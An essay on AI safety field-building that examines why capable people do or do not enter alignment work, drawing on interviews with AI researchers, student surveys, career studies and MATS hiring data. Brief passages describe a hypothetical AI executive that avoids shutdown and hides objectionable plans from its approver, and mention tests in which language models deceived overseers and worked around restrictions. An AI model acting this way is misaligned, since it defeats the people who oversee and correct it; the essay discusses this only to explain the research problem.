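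The main difficulty is small samples. With 50 people on each side of the admission bar and about 70% of them entering the field, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 18 percentage points. The comparison would probably not detect the effect of a programme that raised the rate from 65% to 75%. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling data from several programmes. Rejected applicants may also join a similar programme elsewhere, in which case the comparison would understate the value of having any such programme at all.

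The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. An organiser from ML4Good, which runs short training courses, objected that the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that the design leaves out those top three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to borderline ones. Nobody knows whether a programme's effect is larger for the best applicants or the borderline ones. A lottery among all the strong applicants would measure both, but Kidd opposes a lottery because mentors choose their own fellows and volunteer their time.

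### Did application scores predict engagement?

Yale's EA group ran a small test of whether organisers can predict who will respond to an introduction. The group had advised others to be selective, but then noticed that some people it had barely accepted into its fellowship had become extremely engaged. In *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive*, McCurdy and Woodside compared applicants' scores with how involved they later became and found no correlation. They tentatively advised groups with enough capacity to stop being selective.

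Readers pointed out that the test covered only people the group had admitted. In professional basketball, height may hardly predict which players do best, because nearly all of them are tall. It would still be a mistake to recruit players without considering height. Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted is approximately:

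r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If r is .5 and the admitted group has half the spread (u = .5), the correlation falls to .28. In a group of 20 or 30 students, chance could easily hide a correlation of that size.

Woodside accepted that a lot of selection had happened before the interviews, because students had to fill in a form, do some reading and turn up. He claimed only that, among students who had done all that, interview scores did little to identify who would stay involved. The EA group at the London School of Economics ran a similar analysis and found that its total scores didn't predict engagement either. Some components of the scores did, but this didn't show in the total because of how the group had weighted them.

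So organisers shouldn't be confident that they can pick out the few students who will respond well. Whether a student applies may predict their response better than anything interviewers notice, but this is untested because nobody gave the course to students who hadn't applied.

### Comparing campuses and randomising introductions

To measure the effect of exposure, researchers need to compare people who heard of alignment with similar people who didn't, for example at universities with and without active student groups. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* claims that groups such as Harvard's can "drastically increase" the number of students entering the field. The surveys Emma Abele organised suggest that students are more aware of EA at universities with more outreach, but the surveys didn't follow students into their careers.

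Extra support for groups seems to bring in more students. *Joris P's quick takes* reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism gave some university groups early mentoring and a planning retreat, and that applications for their introductory fellowships rose from an average of 14 per group to 32. Without figures for similar groups that had no extra help, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the support. If 2–10% of those 32 applicants became engaged members, the average group would gain about one to three.

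Studying student groups that close would be a better test of their effect than comparing careers at universities with and without groups. That comparison would mislead, because groups form where some student already cares enough to start one. 80,000 Hours notes that groups easily fall apart without strong organisers, and an organiser's graduation has little to do with how interested the next class of students is. If fewer students from a university entered alignment after its group closed, and the number didn't fall at universities whose groups survived, the group had probably made a difference.

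Randomly choosing who receives an introduction would provide even stronger evidence. Field's experiment with four short texts did this for AI researchers, but it measured only their opinions a few minutes later. An experiment on careers would have to be very large because so few people take up alignment work. If an introduction doubled the share of students who did so from 0.5% to 1%, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 students in each group for years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A large university could do this by randomly assigning first-year students different readings in a compulsory course.

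### What a study of inventors shows about exposure

Economists have separated the effect of exposure from that of ability in a much larger study of inventors. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

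The researchers first used school test scores from New York City to check whether ability explained the gap. Children with high maths scores were much more likely to invent, but differences in third-grade maths scores accounted for less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. Among children with similar maths scores at about age eight, those from rich families were still far more likely to hold a patent as adults.

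A study of children whose families had moved tested whether growing up around inventors had an effect. Children who moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors if they moved at a young age. Parents who choose such areas may be unusual, for instance because they work in technology. Comparing children who arrived at different ages largely deals with this problem, because all of their parents made the same kind of move. The comparison fails only if families that moved early differed from those that moved late in ways that affect invention.

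The kind of invention children grew up around mattered too. Among people living in Boston, those who had grown up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, where many companies make medical devices, in medical devices. Girls were more likely to invent in a given technology if women in their area did so, but the number of male inventors had no such effect. Role models and personal contacts can explain these patterns more easily than better schools can, because better schools should help children with every subject. Bell and colleagues estimated that the gender gap in invention would halve if girls had as much exposure to female inventors as boys have to male ones.

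This is good evidence that where people grow up keeps many of them out of careers they have the ability for. It is also a reason to compare people of equal ability before blaming a lack of talent. For alignment, researchers could compare students with the same grades and courses at universities with and without a safety group.

But exposure in the inventors study means years of living near people who do the work, often from early childhood. Every child has heard of inventors, but some have no adult who can show them what the work involves and help them start. In the expression for W, this kind of exposure raises agreement, motivation and skill as well as awareness. The study is therefore little evidence about the effect of one talk on a 20-year-old. It fits better with the experience of Adam Kaufman, now at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who thought that being around Harvard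 students planning careers in AI safety was "probably necessary" for him to seriously consider such a career.

### Why so few people introduce their friends

If personal contact matters so much, people who already know about alignment could achieve a lot by talking to talented friends. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that someone who works on AI safety for a whole career, and also persuades one equally talented friend to do so, nearly doubles their contribution for a small amount of extra time. In a reply to a comment on the essay, the grantmaker says that people often begin useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students.

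Successful introductions are nonetheless rare. In the 2024 survey, 17.9% of EA members first heard of the movement from a personal contact. Even if all of those contacts were members, that is only about one successful introduction for every five or six members. Nobody seems especially prolific, either. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, no one had introduced more than two of the respondents.

These figures include only successful introductions, and members may have made many more attempts. The average member has made about two introductions if one in ten succeeds, and about nine if one in fifty does. So we can't be certain that people rarely try.

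People who know about alignment may not introduce others to it for several reasons. It is awkward to tell a friend that AI might kill everyone and that they should consider changing careers because of it. People may also assume that anyone clever and interested has already heard, but most sympathetic students at New York University in 2022 had not. Alignment researchers mostly meet each other, so they may know few suitable people outside the field. Some may doubt that they should redirect anyone. One commenter on the essay asked why a person who had spent a decade feeding the homeless ought to work on AI safety instead.

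Incentives may also play a part. Żurek notes that most organisers of university AI safety groups want to become researchers themselves, partly because technical jobs usually pay better. If even the organisers see recruitment as a step towards other work, researchers who don't run groups have less reason to spend time on it.

The help that made a difference was often small. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, remembers that students in Harvard's group kept reminding him to apply for programmes. Nanda already knew some of the people 80,000 Hours introduced him to, but he hadn't thought to ask them about their work.

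## Why people who know of the problem choose other work

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, explained the alignment problem to 97 AI researchers, one at a time, and asked a little over half of them whether they would work on it. Because most of them already had relevant technical skills, their answers show how much disagreement and lack of motivation keep people out of the field once they have heard the argument.

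### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Gates found the other five through recommendations. The largest group was the 38 doctoral students, and only two of the researchers were undergraduates.

The invitation offered payment for a call of 40 to 60 minutes about the benefits and risks of AI. It didn't mention AI safety, so it shouldn't have attracted mainly people who already cared about the subject. But Gates recalled a response rate of "usually <5%" and thought that those who accepted tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to help, to talk about their work or to earn the money. Such people are probably more willing than most to take a stranger's unusual argument seriously, so the interviews are more likely to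 overstate agreement than to understate it.

About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of alignment across all 97 interviews. Gates gave a preliminary figure of 39%, based on 86 transcripts, in a Stanford talk, *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)* (2022). Some researchers had only seen the word on Twitter or had a colleague who worked on alignment, and very few knew the arguments in detail.

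Gates explained the problem with an imaginary AI chief executive. Its owner tells it to maximise profit, but also not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into a mathematical goal, so the system might pursue something its designers never intended. It might also notice that its plans fail if someone switches it off. If a person has to approve its plans from a one-page memo, it could leave out anything that would make that person refuse. This second argument, about instrumental incentives, is close to the idea of instrumental convergence.

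| Question | People with a usable answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Will highly intelligent systems fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and is this dangerous? | 95 | 55 (58%) agreed at some point |
| Will they have an incentive to avoid shutdown, and is this dangerous? | 91 | 55 (60%) agreed at some point |
| Would you work on alignment? | 51 | 3 already did, 13 were interested, 35 were not |
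| Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs? (asked five to six months later) | 82 | 42 (51%) said yes |
| Did it cause you to take any new actions in your work? (asked five to six months later) | 82 | 12 (15%) said yes |

The figures overstate agreement because they include anyone who agreed at any point in the conversation. At least 18 of the 55 people who accepted the first argument also rejected it at some point. One person sorted most of the answers, and nobody systematically checked the results. The safest conclusion is that the researchers were roughly evenly divided.

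Even so, 30 of the roughly 57 researchers who had never heard of alignment accepted the first argument once someone explained it to them. Since these were skilled people, that supports the exposure explanation.

Accepting the first argument made little difference to whether people wanted to work on alignment. Of the 37 people who accepted it and said whether they would do this work, 12 (32%) were interested or already did so. Of the 13 who had not accepted it, four (31%) were interested. The comparison is rough because Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments or thought that advanced AI would never arrive, so the 13 who answered were probably more open-minded than others who had not accepted the argument. Still, 25 people agreed that the problem was real but preferred to do something else. In the New York University survey, nearly half of the students who put the risk of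 extinction at 10% or more did not call reducing it a priority.

Having heard of alignment before the interview made little difference to people's interest in working on it either. Among those who answered the question about working on it, 36% of those who had heard of it (about nine of 25) were interested or already involved, compared with 27% of those who had not (about seven of 26). The first group includes three people who already worked on alignment and so had to have heard of it. Without them, its figure is also 27% (about six of 22).

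Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of about .37 among 67 people), but New York University students with higher SAT scores were slightly less persuaded by a short argument about AI. Perhaps critical people are more easily persuaded by an hour's conversation, in which they can raise objections and hear replies, than by a few sentences on a screen. The result could also be a coincidence, because the analysis tested dozens of relationships.

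### What the researchers did afterwards

In late July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask for permission to publish their transcripts and added the two questions about the interview's effects. Eighty-two replied.

The 51% who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs had not necessarily become more worried about AI. Of the 47 people who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the other 35. Unconvinced researchers may have found the conversation interesting or left with clearer reasons for disagreeing. People may also have been reluctant to tell a friendly interviewer that the conversation had no effect on them.

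Twelve people said they had done something new in their work, which is a high number for a single conversation. But they could only answer yes or no, so the new action could have been anything from reading a paper to starting a project. None of the 12 had told Gates they were interested in working on alignment. Of the 13 who had, 11 answered the later question, and all 11 said no.

With only 11 people, this could be chance, but it suggests that telling an interviewer "I'd be interested" is a poor guide to what someone will do, as the clicks at New York University also showed. Of the 34 interviewed researchers who accepted the argument and weren't already doing the work, nine (about a quarter) were newly interested. The share who would change their plans must be lower.

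### Their reasons, and which ones still apply

Nearly all of the interested researchers said they would need to know more, have a specific research question or have some incentive to switch. Some called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet agreed on its main questions or how to answer them. A machine learning researcher could accept the general argument and still finish the call without knowing what to work on.

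This obstacle no longer exists in much of AI safety. Safety papers are now common at the main machine learning conferences, so a researcher can start from a published result with code and known weaknesses. But it remains for anyone who wants to align systems far more capable than people and doubts that research on current models will help.

Incentives have also improved, and a researcher no longer has to give up publications or a salary to work on safety. Safety papers have won major awards. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) mentions more than 300 AI safety roles on the organization's job board in September 2025 and says readers don't need ten years of experience or a niche set of skills. It is unclear whether there are enough openings for everyone qualified.

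Other researchers wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems before working on it. In the June 2022 talk, Gates agreed that nothing like instrumental incentives arose in the systems of the time, and thought those systems weren't yet good enough at reasoning. Researchers have since run tests in which language models deceived their overseers and worked around restrictions. One can still argue that these tests are artificial, but they give researchers examples to study.

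One researcher tried working on long-term safety and found it depressing because they couldn't find a community of people doing the same. This is less likely now that safety researchers meet in large numbers at the main conferences, though it could still happen to someone at a university with no safety group.

The hardest reason to overcome was that these researchers didn't see alignment as their problem, because they had other interests, skills and positions, or thought they were too far from the forefront of AI to contribute. Most were not very interested in changing fields, which Gates found understandable because it is a lot of work. More information about alignment would not remove this obstacle. A specialist in medical imaging, for example, may have spent ten years building a reputation, and would still have to start again among younger people who know more.

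Students have invested much less in a field than established researchers have, so more of them might be willing to switch. A summer 2022 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts found that those with five years' experience or less were more concerned about the risks than those with more. But Gates's interviews found no clear difference by age, and people who are concerned may still be unwilling to switch.

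At least five of the 35 researchers listed in the table as not interested had answered that they already worked on safety, meaning the safety of present-day systems, rather than saying no. Gates was asking about long-term safety and counted them as uninterested. Some of them would count as part of the field under the broad definitions that many people now use.

Many researchers also assumed that society, the leading AI companies or the government was dealing with the problem. Better information could change that belief, since few outsiders know how small the field is. Coverage in 2026 of AI's risks may have had mixed effects, because people who learn that AI companies employ safety researchers could conclude either that they should join them or that the problem is already being handled.

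What people read about alignment also affects whether they can picture themselves working on it. In a small pilot, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, 28 machine learning researchers rated several introductory readings. They preferred pieces written for their own field to more philosophical ones. The preferred pieces tended to be technical and written by other machine learning researchers. Some people who seem uninterested in the problem may only have disliked a particular introduction to it, though the pilot doesn't show that technical readings lead to more career changes.

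### What interested people said they lacked

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, surveyed people about why they did not work on AI safety, what information they were missing and what would help them. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares the answers from industry and academia. The question about missing information had 38 respondents from industry and 27 from academia, and the question about what would help had 89 from industry and 31 from academia.

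The academics were more likely to want reading lists, overviews of the field and ideas for projects. People in industry were more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and credentials that would impress an employer. To the analyst's surprise, they were also more concerned about funding, possibly because an academic can often take up a new topic without leaving a salaried post, while an engineer at a software company usually has to resign.

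These answers come from people who already cared about the problem. One of the survey's organisers estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. So the survey provides little evidence about people who heard the argument and lost interest, but it helps show what holds back people who want to do the work.

The organiser remembered that a substantial share of respondents, somewhere between 20% and 70%, had asked for a kind of help that already existed without their knowing it, though that range is too wide to use as an estimate. *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*, a long reply to respondents' wish lists, answers requests as basic as a list of resources, as well as requests to work with someone more experienced. People who know about the alignment problem can still lack exposure to the courses, mentors and jobs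 that would let them work on it. They don't need persuading, and telling them what is available takes little effort.

In a separate survey of 61 people connected with the alignment course that BlueDot Impact now runs, the great majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and only two said they would seek funding. Most newly interested people therefore seem to look for existing positions instead of creating their own.

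### How selective universities steer students

Most students have never been asked whether they would work on alignment. By the time they might consider it, many have already started applying for jobs in finance, consulting or technology. For *Career Funneling* (2016), Binder, Davis and Bloom interviewed 39 students and 17 recent graduates of Harvard and Stanford in 2013 and 2014 to find out how students come to apply for these jobs.

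Most of the interviewees had arrived at university with high ambitions and little idea of what jobs existed. Only two, whose parents worked on Wall Street, had any basic knowledge of finance, and none knew anything about consulting. When he arrived, one Harvard student had never heard of the consulting firm McKinsey and didn't know that big investment banks existed. Three years later he disliked a good deal about both professions, including the hours, but still expected to apply for consulting jobs.

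Campus recruitment did the most to change their minds. At Stanford, information sessions began on the first day of classes, and applications to the three leading consulting firms were due about two weeks later. For students who had spent their lives winning structured competitions, recruitment was another one, with jobs at a few employers as the prizes. They saw their friends enter, worried about wasting an elite degree, and came to regard other jobs as ordinary. When they talked about jobs this way, they passed the same expectations on to younger students.

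Casual conversation also led one student to pursue a career she hadn't planned. A social science student at Stanford overheard older students discussing their computer science projects in a dining hall and couldn't understand them. She wanted to, and eventually decided to take a master's degree in a computing field so that she could work in educational technology.

Binder and colleagues first looked for interviewees through student clubs for finance, consulting and law, and later recruited more widely. Over half of their sample was considering finance or consulting, so the interviews can't show how common each experience was. They are better evidence of how students come to want these jobs, a process that was similar at two universities with quite different cultures.

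The interviews support the exposure explanation. If students who had never heard of consulting can want to be consultants by their third year, their lack of interest in alignment at 18 doesn't mean they are a poor fit. But banks and consulting firms give students far more than information. They spend hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year on recruiting at elite universities, and they bring job interviews, deadlines, salaries and a crowd of other applicants. A student group with a weekly reading course offers very little of this.

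Graduates still choose the same sectors. In Avila Edwards, Hsu and Mete (2026), in *The Graduating Class of 2026*, a survey of Harvard seniors, 62% were going straight to work, and about half of those were entering one of the three:

| Sector | Share of those starting work | Expect over $110,000 in the first year | Expect over $130,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | nearly 20% | 78% | 31% |
| Consulting | 17% | about half | none |
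| Technology | 15% | nearly 75% | nearly 58% |

For Harvard's class of 2025, the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, reported 21% in finance, 18% in technology and 14% in consulting. These students earn much more than most graduates. The *Winter 2026 Salary Survey Executive Summary* (2026) from NACE, an American association of universities and employers, projects an average starting salary of $81,535 for computer science graduates, the best-paid group of majors.

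More than half of the seniors entering finance or consulting said that salary or prestige was the main reason for their plans, compared with 13% of other graduates. Learning about alignment would change little for students with those motives unless the work also offered money or status. It could, because a job on an AI company's safety team is also a technology job and would fall under that category in the survey.

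Consulting gives a rough idea of how many students a field can attract when everyone has heard of it. Every student Binder and colleagues interviewed knew of consulting by the time of the interview, and it pays well and recruits widely. Yet only about a tenth of Harvard's class of 2026 were going into it (17% of the 62% who were starting work). Alignment might appeal more to some students, particularly those who care most about its purpose, but it requires rarer skills. Even if everyone had heard of alignment, it probably wouldn't attract a larger share of students than consulting does.

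Many of these graduates don't plan to stay. The Harvard Crimson (2023) found that among seniors in the class of 2023, only 37% of those entering finance and 5% of those entering consulting hoped to be in the same industry ten years later. Some take the job to learn skills or put off choosing a career, so they might be easier to interest in alignment at 25 than at 21, though by then they may also have grown used to the salary.

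Students are at least partly aware of this process. *Buying Into Selling Out*, a Stanford thesis, examines how students there understand it and justify taking part in it. A student who needs a justification presumably knows there were other options, though perhaps not that alignment was one of them.

About a fifth of Harvard's class of 2026 had changed their career plans because of advances in AI. The share was 36% among those entering technology. More than half of the class thought AI would reduce their job prospects, so those who changed plans were probably responding more often to the job market than to the risk of catastrophe. Their answers still show that students will change their plans when they believe AI affects them personally.

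### Rejecting longtermism

Some people understand the case for alignment work but refuse to do it on principle. One version of the case depends on longtermism, which depends on the claims that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that we can predictably improve their lives.

Thoughtful people reject each of these claims or what follows from them. Some believe we should improve people's lives but have no duty to create more happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the billions never born lose nothing. Others care about future people but doubt that anybody can foresee the effects of a choice over thousands of years. A third group accepts all three claims but still prefers the certainty of helping someone now to a tiny chance of affecting a vast future.

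More exposure is unlikely to settle this disagreement, because philosophers who have studied the arguments for years still disagree. But it could show more people that the case for working on alignment doesn't depend on longtermism. If advanced AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone alive, the expected number of deaths would be 1% of about eight billion, or 80 million, without counting future people. Gates similarly noted in the talk that people who care only about the next two or three generations still have reason to invest more in safety.

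The case for alignment may not depend on longtermism, so a student who rejects longtermism after a talk on existential risk might still be persuaded by an introduction that doesn't rely on it. Neither introduction would persuade someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero.

### Judging present harms more pressing

Other people think AI's present harms deserve attention first. In the interviews, 17 researchers said misuse of AI worried them more than misalignment, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. The interviews took place around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and some researchers worried about nuclear war.

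There is a good case for working on present harms. A biased hiring system hurts people who can be identified, and a researcher can check whether a correction has helped them. Researchers working on a system that doesn't exist yet can't check their work this way, and they may be studying the wrong kind of system. Supporters of alignment work reply that the potential harm from future systems is much larger and could be irreversible, so waiting for clear feedback would mean acting too late.

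Part of this disagreement is about values, and part is about what AI will be able to do and when. Exposure to evidence might change people's predictions. Five of the researchers who thought AI with general human abilities would never arrive were asked whether they would work on alignment, and all five were uninterested. Among those who thought it would arrive eventually, the ones who expected it sooner were more interested. People whose predictions have changed since 2022 have a reason to reconsider, unless they chose other work because they feel a stronger duty to people suffering now.

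A student who cares mainly about present harms might help reduce both those harms and the risks from advanced AI by working on robustness, meaning how reliably a system behaves in unusual conditions. Gates thought that robustness research was more likely to carry over to advanced AI than research on fairness in today's systems.

### Doubting that the research helps

People can also believe that the danger is serious but that alignment research won't reduce it. The researchers in the interviews often expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, because systems that ignore instructions are bad products and companies have a strong incentive to fix them. The usual reply is that commercial pressure corrects only the failures customers notice, so a system that behaved well during testing and badly later would still sell until it failed.

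Some thought it was too early to work on alignment. Gates had some sympathy with this view, because a researcher in the 1950s who worried about AI could have made little progress without knowing about the methods behind modern systems. If several more breakthroughs of that size lie ahead, today's research may also be wasted. The objection has weakened for people who expect systems like today's to become much more capable, but it still has force if a new approach is expected to replace them.

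Others think that technical research can't succeed in time and that only large-scale political or cultural change would help. Still others worry that alignment research speeds up the AI development they fear, since a model that follows instructions better is also a more useful product. The standard example is training models on human preferences, which came partly from alignment research and helped make chatbots popular.

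An introduction to the field could weaken the belief that companies will handle the problem, but further reading may create doubts about alignment research. Someone has to know a fair amount about this research to argue that it speeds up AI development, and some of the harshest critics of current methods work in the field. A person who leaves alignment for policy work because of such doubts is still working on AI safety.

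### Distrust of effective altruism

Some objections concern the people who promote alignment. In June 2022, Gates listed three sources of money for alignment research. One was the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023.

Critics argued that a movement devoted to doing the most good had made it easier for him to excuse doing wrong, and that its leaders had been too trusting of a major donor. They also objected that the field depended on a few very rich people, whose priorities could decide which research took place. Defenders replied that one man's fraud doesn't refute a set of ideas, and that most versions of those ideas forbid fraud. Neither argument shows whether advanced AI is dangerous, but people often judge an unfamiliar claim by who makes it, which is reasonable when they lack the time to check it.

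This distrust doesn't appear to be common among students. In the campus interviews after FTX's collapse, few of the students who had encountered effective altruism mentioned the company or its founder. But the question was not about trust in the movement, so some may have had doubts they didn't mention.

Hearing more about effective altruism probably wouldn't win over people who distrust it, and might confirm their suspicions. A machine learning lecturer could interest them in alignment by presenting it separately from the movement. They could then join a university laboratory or an AI company without attending an effective altruism event. Avoiding the movement's money would be harder, because Coefficient Giving, which has close ties to it, has funded many of the student groups and training programmes that lead into the field.

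## Skills the work needs, and how many places there are

A student who accepts the case for alignment and wants to work on it still needs the right skills and an open place. In the expression for W, s is the share with the skills and P is the number of places. Most of the evidence on both comes from MATS, which interviews employers and keeps detailed records of its applicants. MATS also raises money to train people for these jobs, so it has an incentive to believe the field needs more trained people.

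### What employers want

In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). It sorted the people who do safety research into three types:

- Connectors turn theoretical ideas about AI risk into new lines of experimental research. Paul Christiano is one, and so is Buck Shlegeris, known for his work on AI control.
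- Iterators run many experiments quickly, usually within an existing line of research, and use each result to choose the next experiment. Neel Nanda is an example.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating results.

| Employer or funder | Wants most | Wants next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
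| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Few employers wanted connectors, because most small organisations exist to pursue one founder's ideas and need people to test them. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" but their ideas weren't very good. Yet many MATS applicants hoped to become connectors. So some people who can't find a place, however talented, are looking for work that hardly anyone is hiring for.

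Some types are also easier to recruit from outside the field than others. Amplifiers are common in other industries, and organisations often hire ones who know little about AI safety. Iterators may need six months or more to learn the subject. MATS thought it nearly impossible to hire connectors from outside, because the best way to learn to reason about AI safety is to do it for a long time, preferably while debating with others who do the same.

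John Teichman of MATS held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Employers still preferred iterators, but above all they wanted people who needed little supervision, because they had too few senior researchers to provide it. They put the most trust in recommendations from people they knew who had worked with the candidate. Teichman describes his findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

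A recommendation of this kind is hard to get from outside the field. A professor's letter counts for little because, as one interviewee put it, every professor says their students are brilliant. So a good student who has just heard of alignment usually needs a fellowship before a job, both to learn and so that someone trusted can watch them work.

### Ability, engineering, judgement and leadership

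"Talent" covers several abilities, and MATS gives them very different weights. For its experimental track in summer 2026, it scored applicants with a formula set out in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned set of analyses of the programme's records:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS based half of an applicant's technical score on machine learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics, so mathematics made up only 7% of the total score. It also reduced the research score by 15% if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent field and by 40% if it was in a distant one. An outstanding researcher from a distant field could therefore lose a fifth of the total score.

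General ability matters less in this formula than the usual proxies for talent, such as olympiad medals, would suggest. A few of the people MATS interviewed in 2024 thought a measure of general intelligence was enough to identify a future connector, but most disagreed. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) found a similar result for CodeSignal, a timed programming test. In three rounds of MATS, applicants with higher scores were considerably more likely to get in, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Like the Yale interviews, these ratings cover only people who had already been selected, so they don't show that a very low score is harmless.

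Much of the work at AI companies is engineering, and new employees have to learn a very large existing codebase. Teichman distinguishes the companies' safety researchers, who try out new methods, from the engineers who build those methods into products without making the products worse at anything else. Companies mostly fill the engineering posts from their own staff, because the work takes years of industry experience and nobody can practise it elsewhere. Students are therefore much more likely to start in research.

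Teichman's interviewees thought research judgement, which they called "research taste", was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It means choosing a promising question, keeping it manageable and knowing when to give up on it, all without constant advice. It's also hard to spot. The most widely accepted way to recognise a good connector was to have several experts talk with the person over weeks.

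Leadership matters early because teams are growing faster than their supply of managers. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that some people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Teams like these hesitate to hire people who won't soon be able to lead others. But several employers in 2024 had noticed that people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, so few people may have both that vision and the ability to compromise.

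Applications are a poor guide to how well someone will do. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares MATS fellows' application data with their mentors' later ratings. In three successive rounds, the application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. These figures overstate how well applications predict ratings, because each round had only 55 to 67 fellows. In the last two rounds, with at least seven measures for each fellow, chance alone would account for more than a tenth of the variation. MATS can probably recognise applicants who are likely to fail, but it has little basis for ranking the good ones.

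### Whether suitable people are rare

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case that almost nobody is suited to the work. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he argues that a funder can't pay $5 million each to people with proven brilliance in other fields and expect great alignment work. His argument has several parts:

- These people succeeded in fields that show quickly whether a result is good. They might not do as well where feedback is slow or absent.
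- They chose fields in which others would easily recognise their brilliance, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere.
- They probably don't know where the real difficulties of alignment lie, so they can't distinguish good work from bad.
- Funders can't distinguish it either, so money would pay for a great deal of work that looks like progress and isn't.

Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone who waited to be persuaded will do important work. His test of a core researcher is whether the person could have written his essay unprompted, not just agreed with it after reading it. If he is right, exposure would add almost nobody to the most important part of the field, because the people suited to it would have noticed the problem by themselves.

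The point about feedback is the strongest. A method for aligning systems far more capable than people might work on every system weak enough to test safely, then fail on the first one too capable to test safely. Someone used to learning from failed attempts would have no advantage there and might be too confident.

It is much less clear that a good researcher must discover the problem alone. Climate scientists can contribute without each having discovered global warming, and people often find flaws in a theory that someone else explained to them. Yudkowsky concedes that very able people have better odds than a random person, particularly if they are in their twenties, are interested, and have done the reading. He also imagines a world that handles AI better, in which half the people who would have gone into string theory worked on alignment instead and made real progress. If string theorists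 could have done that, suitable people can't be as rare as the rest of his argument implies, though in his imagined world they also started earlier.

The opposing argument is that many able people have never tried alignment work. A student who is good at mathematics and programming may rule it out after meeting researchers who seem far ahead, even though part of the difference is vocabulary the student could learn in a few weeks. A better test would be to spend a few months reading, repeating published experiments and attempting a small project. Such a trial is short compared with a career, so it can be worthwhile even for someone who will probably fail.

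A simple calculation shows how small the chance of success can be. Suppose that:

- t is the length of the trial, in years, during which the person achieves nothing else
- Y is the number of working years that matter
- k is how much more useful a suitable person would be in alignment than in their next-best job
- p is the chance that the trial shows the person to be suitable

The trial is worthwhile if:

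p × (k − 1) × (Y − t) > t

For someone who would be twice as useful in alignment (k = 2), a three-month trial in a 40-year career is worthwhile if p is above 0.6%. If only the next five years matter, because AI may soon change everything, p must be above about 5%.

The formula assumes that a few months are enough to find out, but employers have doubts. Teichman's interviewees said three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. So a short trial can show whether someone enjoys running experiments and is good at it, but not whether they have the judgement to lead a new line of research.

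Some programmes already select people by having them do the work. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (DMANET, 2025) announced that Nanda's part of MATS would give about 32 candidates five weeks of online training in early 2026, after which only some would continue to the full programme. Some employers told Teichman they would like four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, though with less research from each.

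MATS's interviews support both arguments, but for different jobs. Nearly all iterators had proved themselves in another field before they came to AI safety, often as engineers in industry or academia, so people with visible achievements elsewhere can evidently learn to do that work. Connectors are hard to hire from outside the field, which fits Yudkowsky's view much better. He would reply that most iterators are working on problems where they can appear to succeed, not on the ones that decide whether anybody survives. That reply reopens the earlier dispute over whether research on current models teaches us anything about superintelligent ones.

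An experiment could narrow the disagreement. A funder could find a hundred accomplished mathematicians, physicists and engineers who had never considered alignment, and offer a randomly chosen half of them six months' pay and a good mentor. Judges would read their work alongside work by established researchers, without knowing who wrote what. Yudkowsky would expect the newcomers to produce almost nothing of value on the hardest problems, however well they were paid. His opponents would expect at least a few to do well. The half who received no offer would show how many such people turn to alignment anyway.

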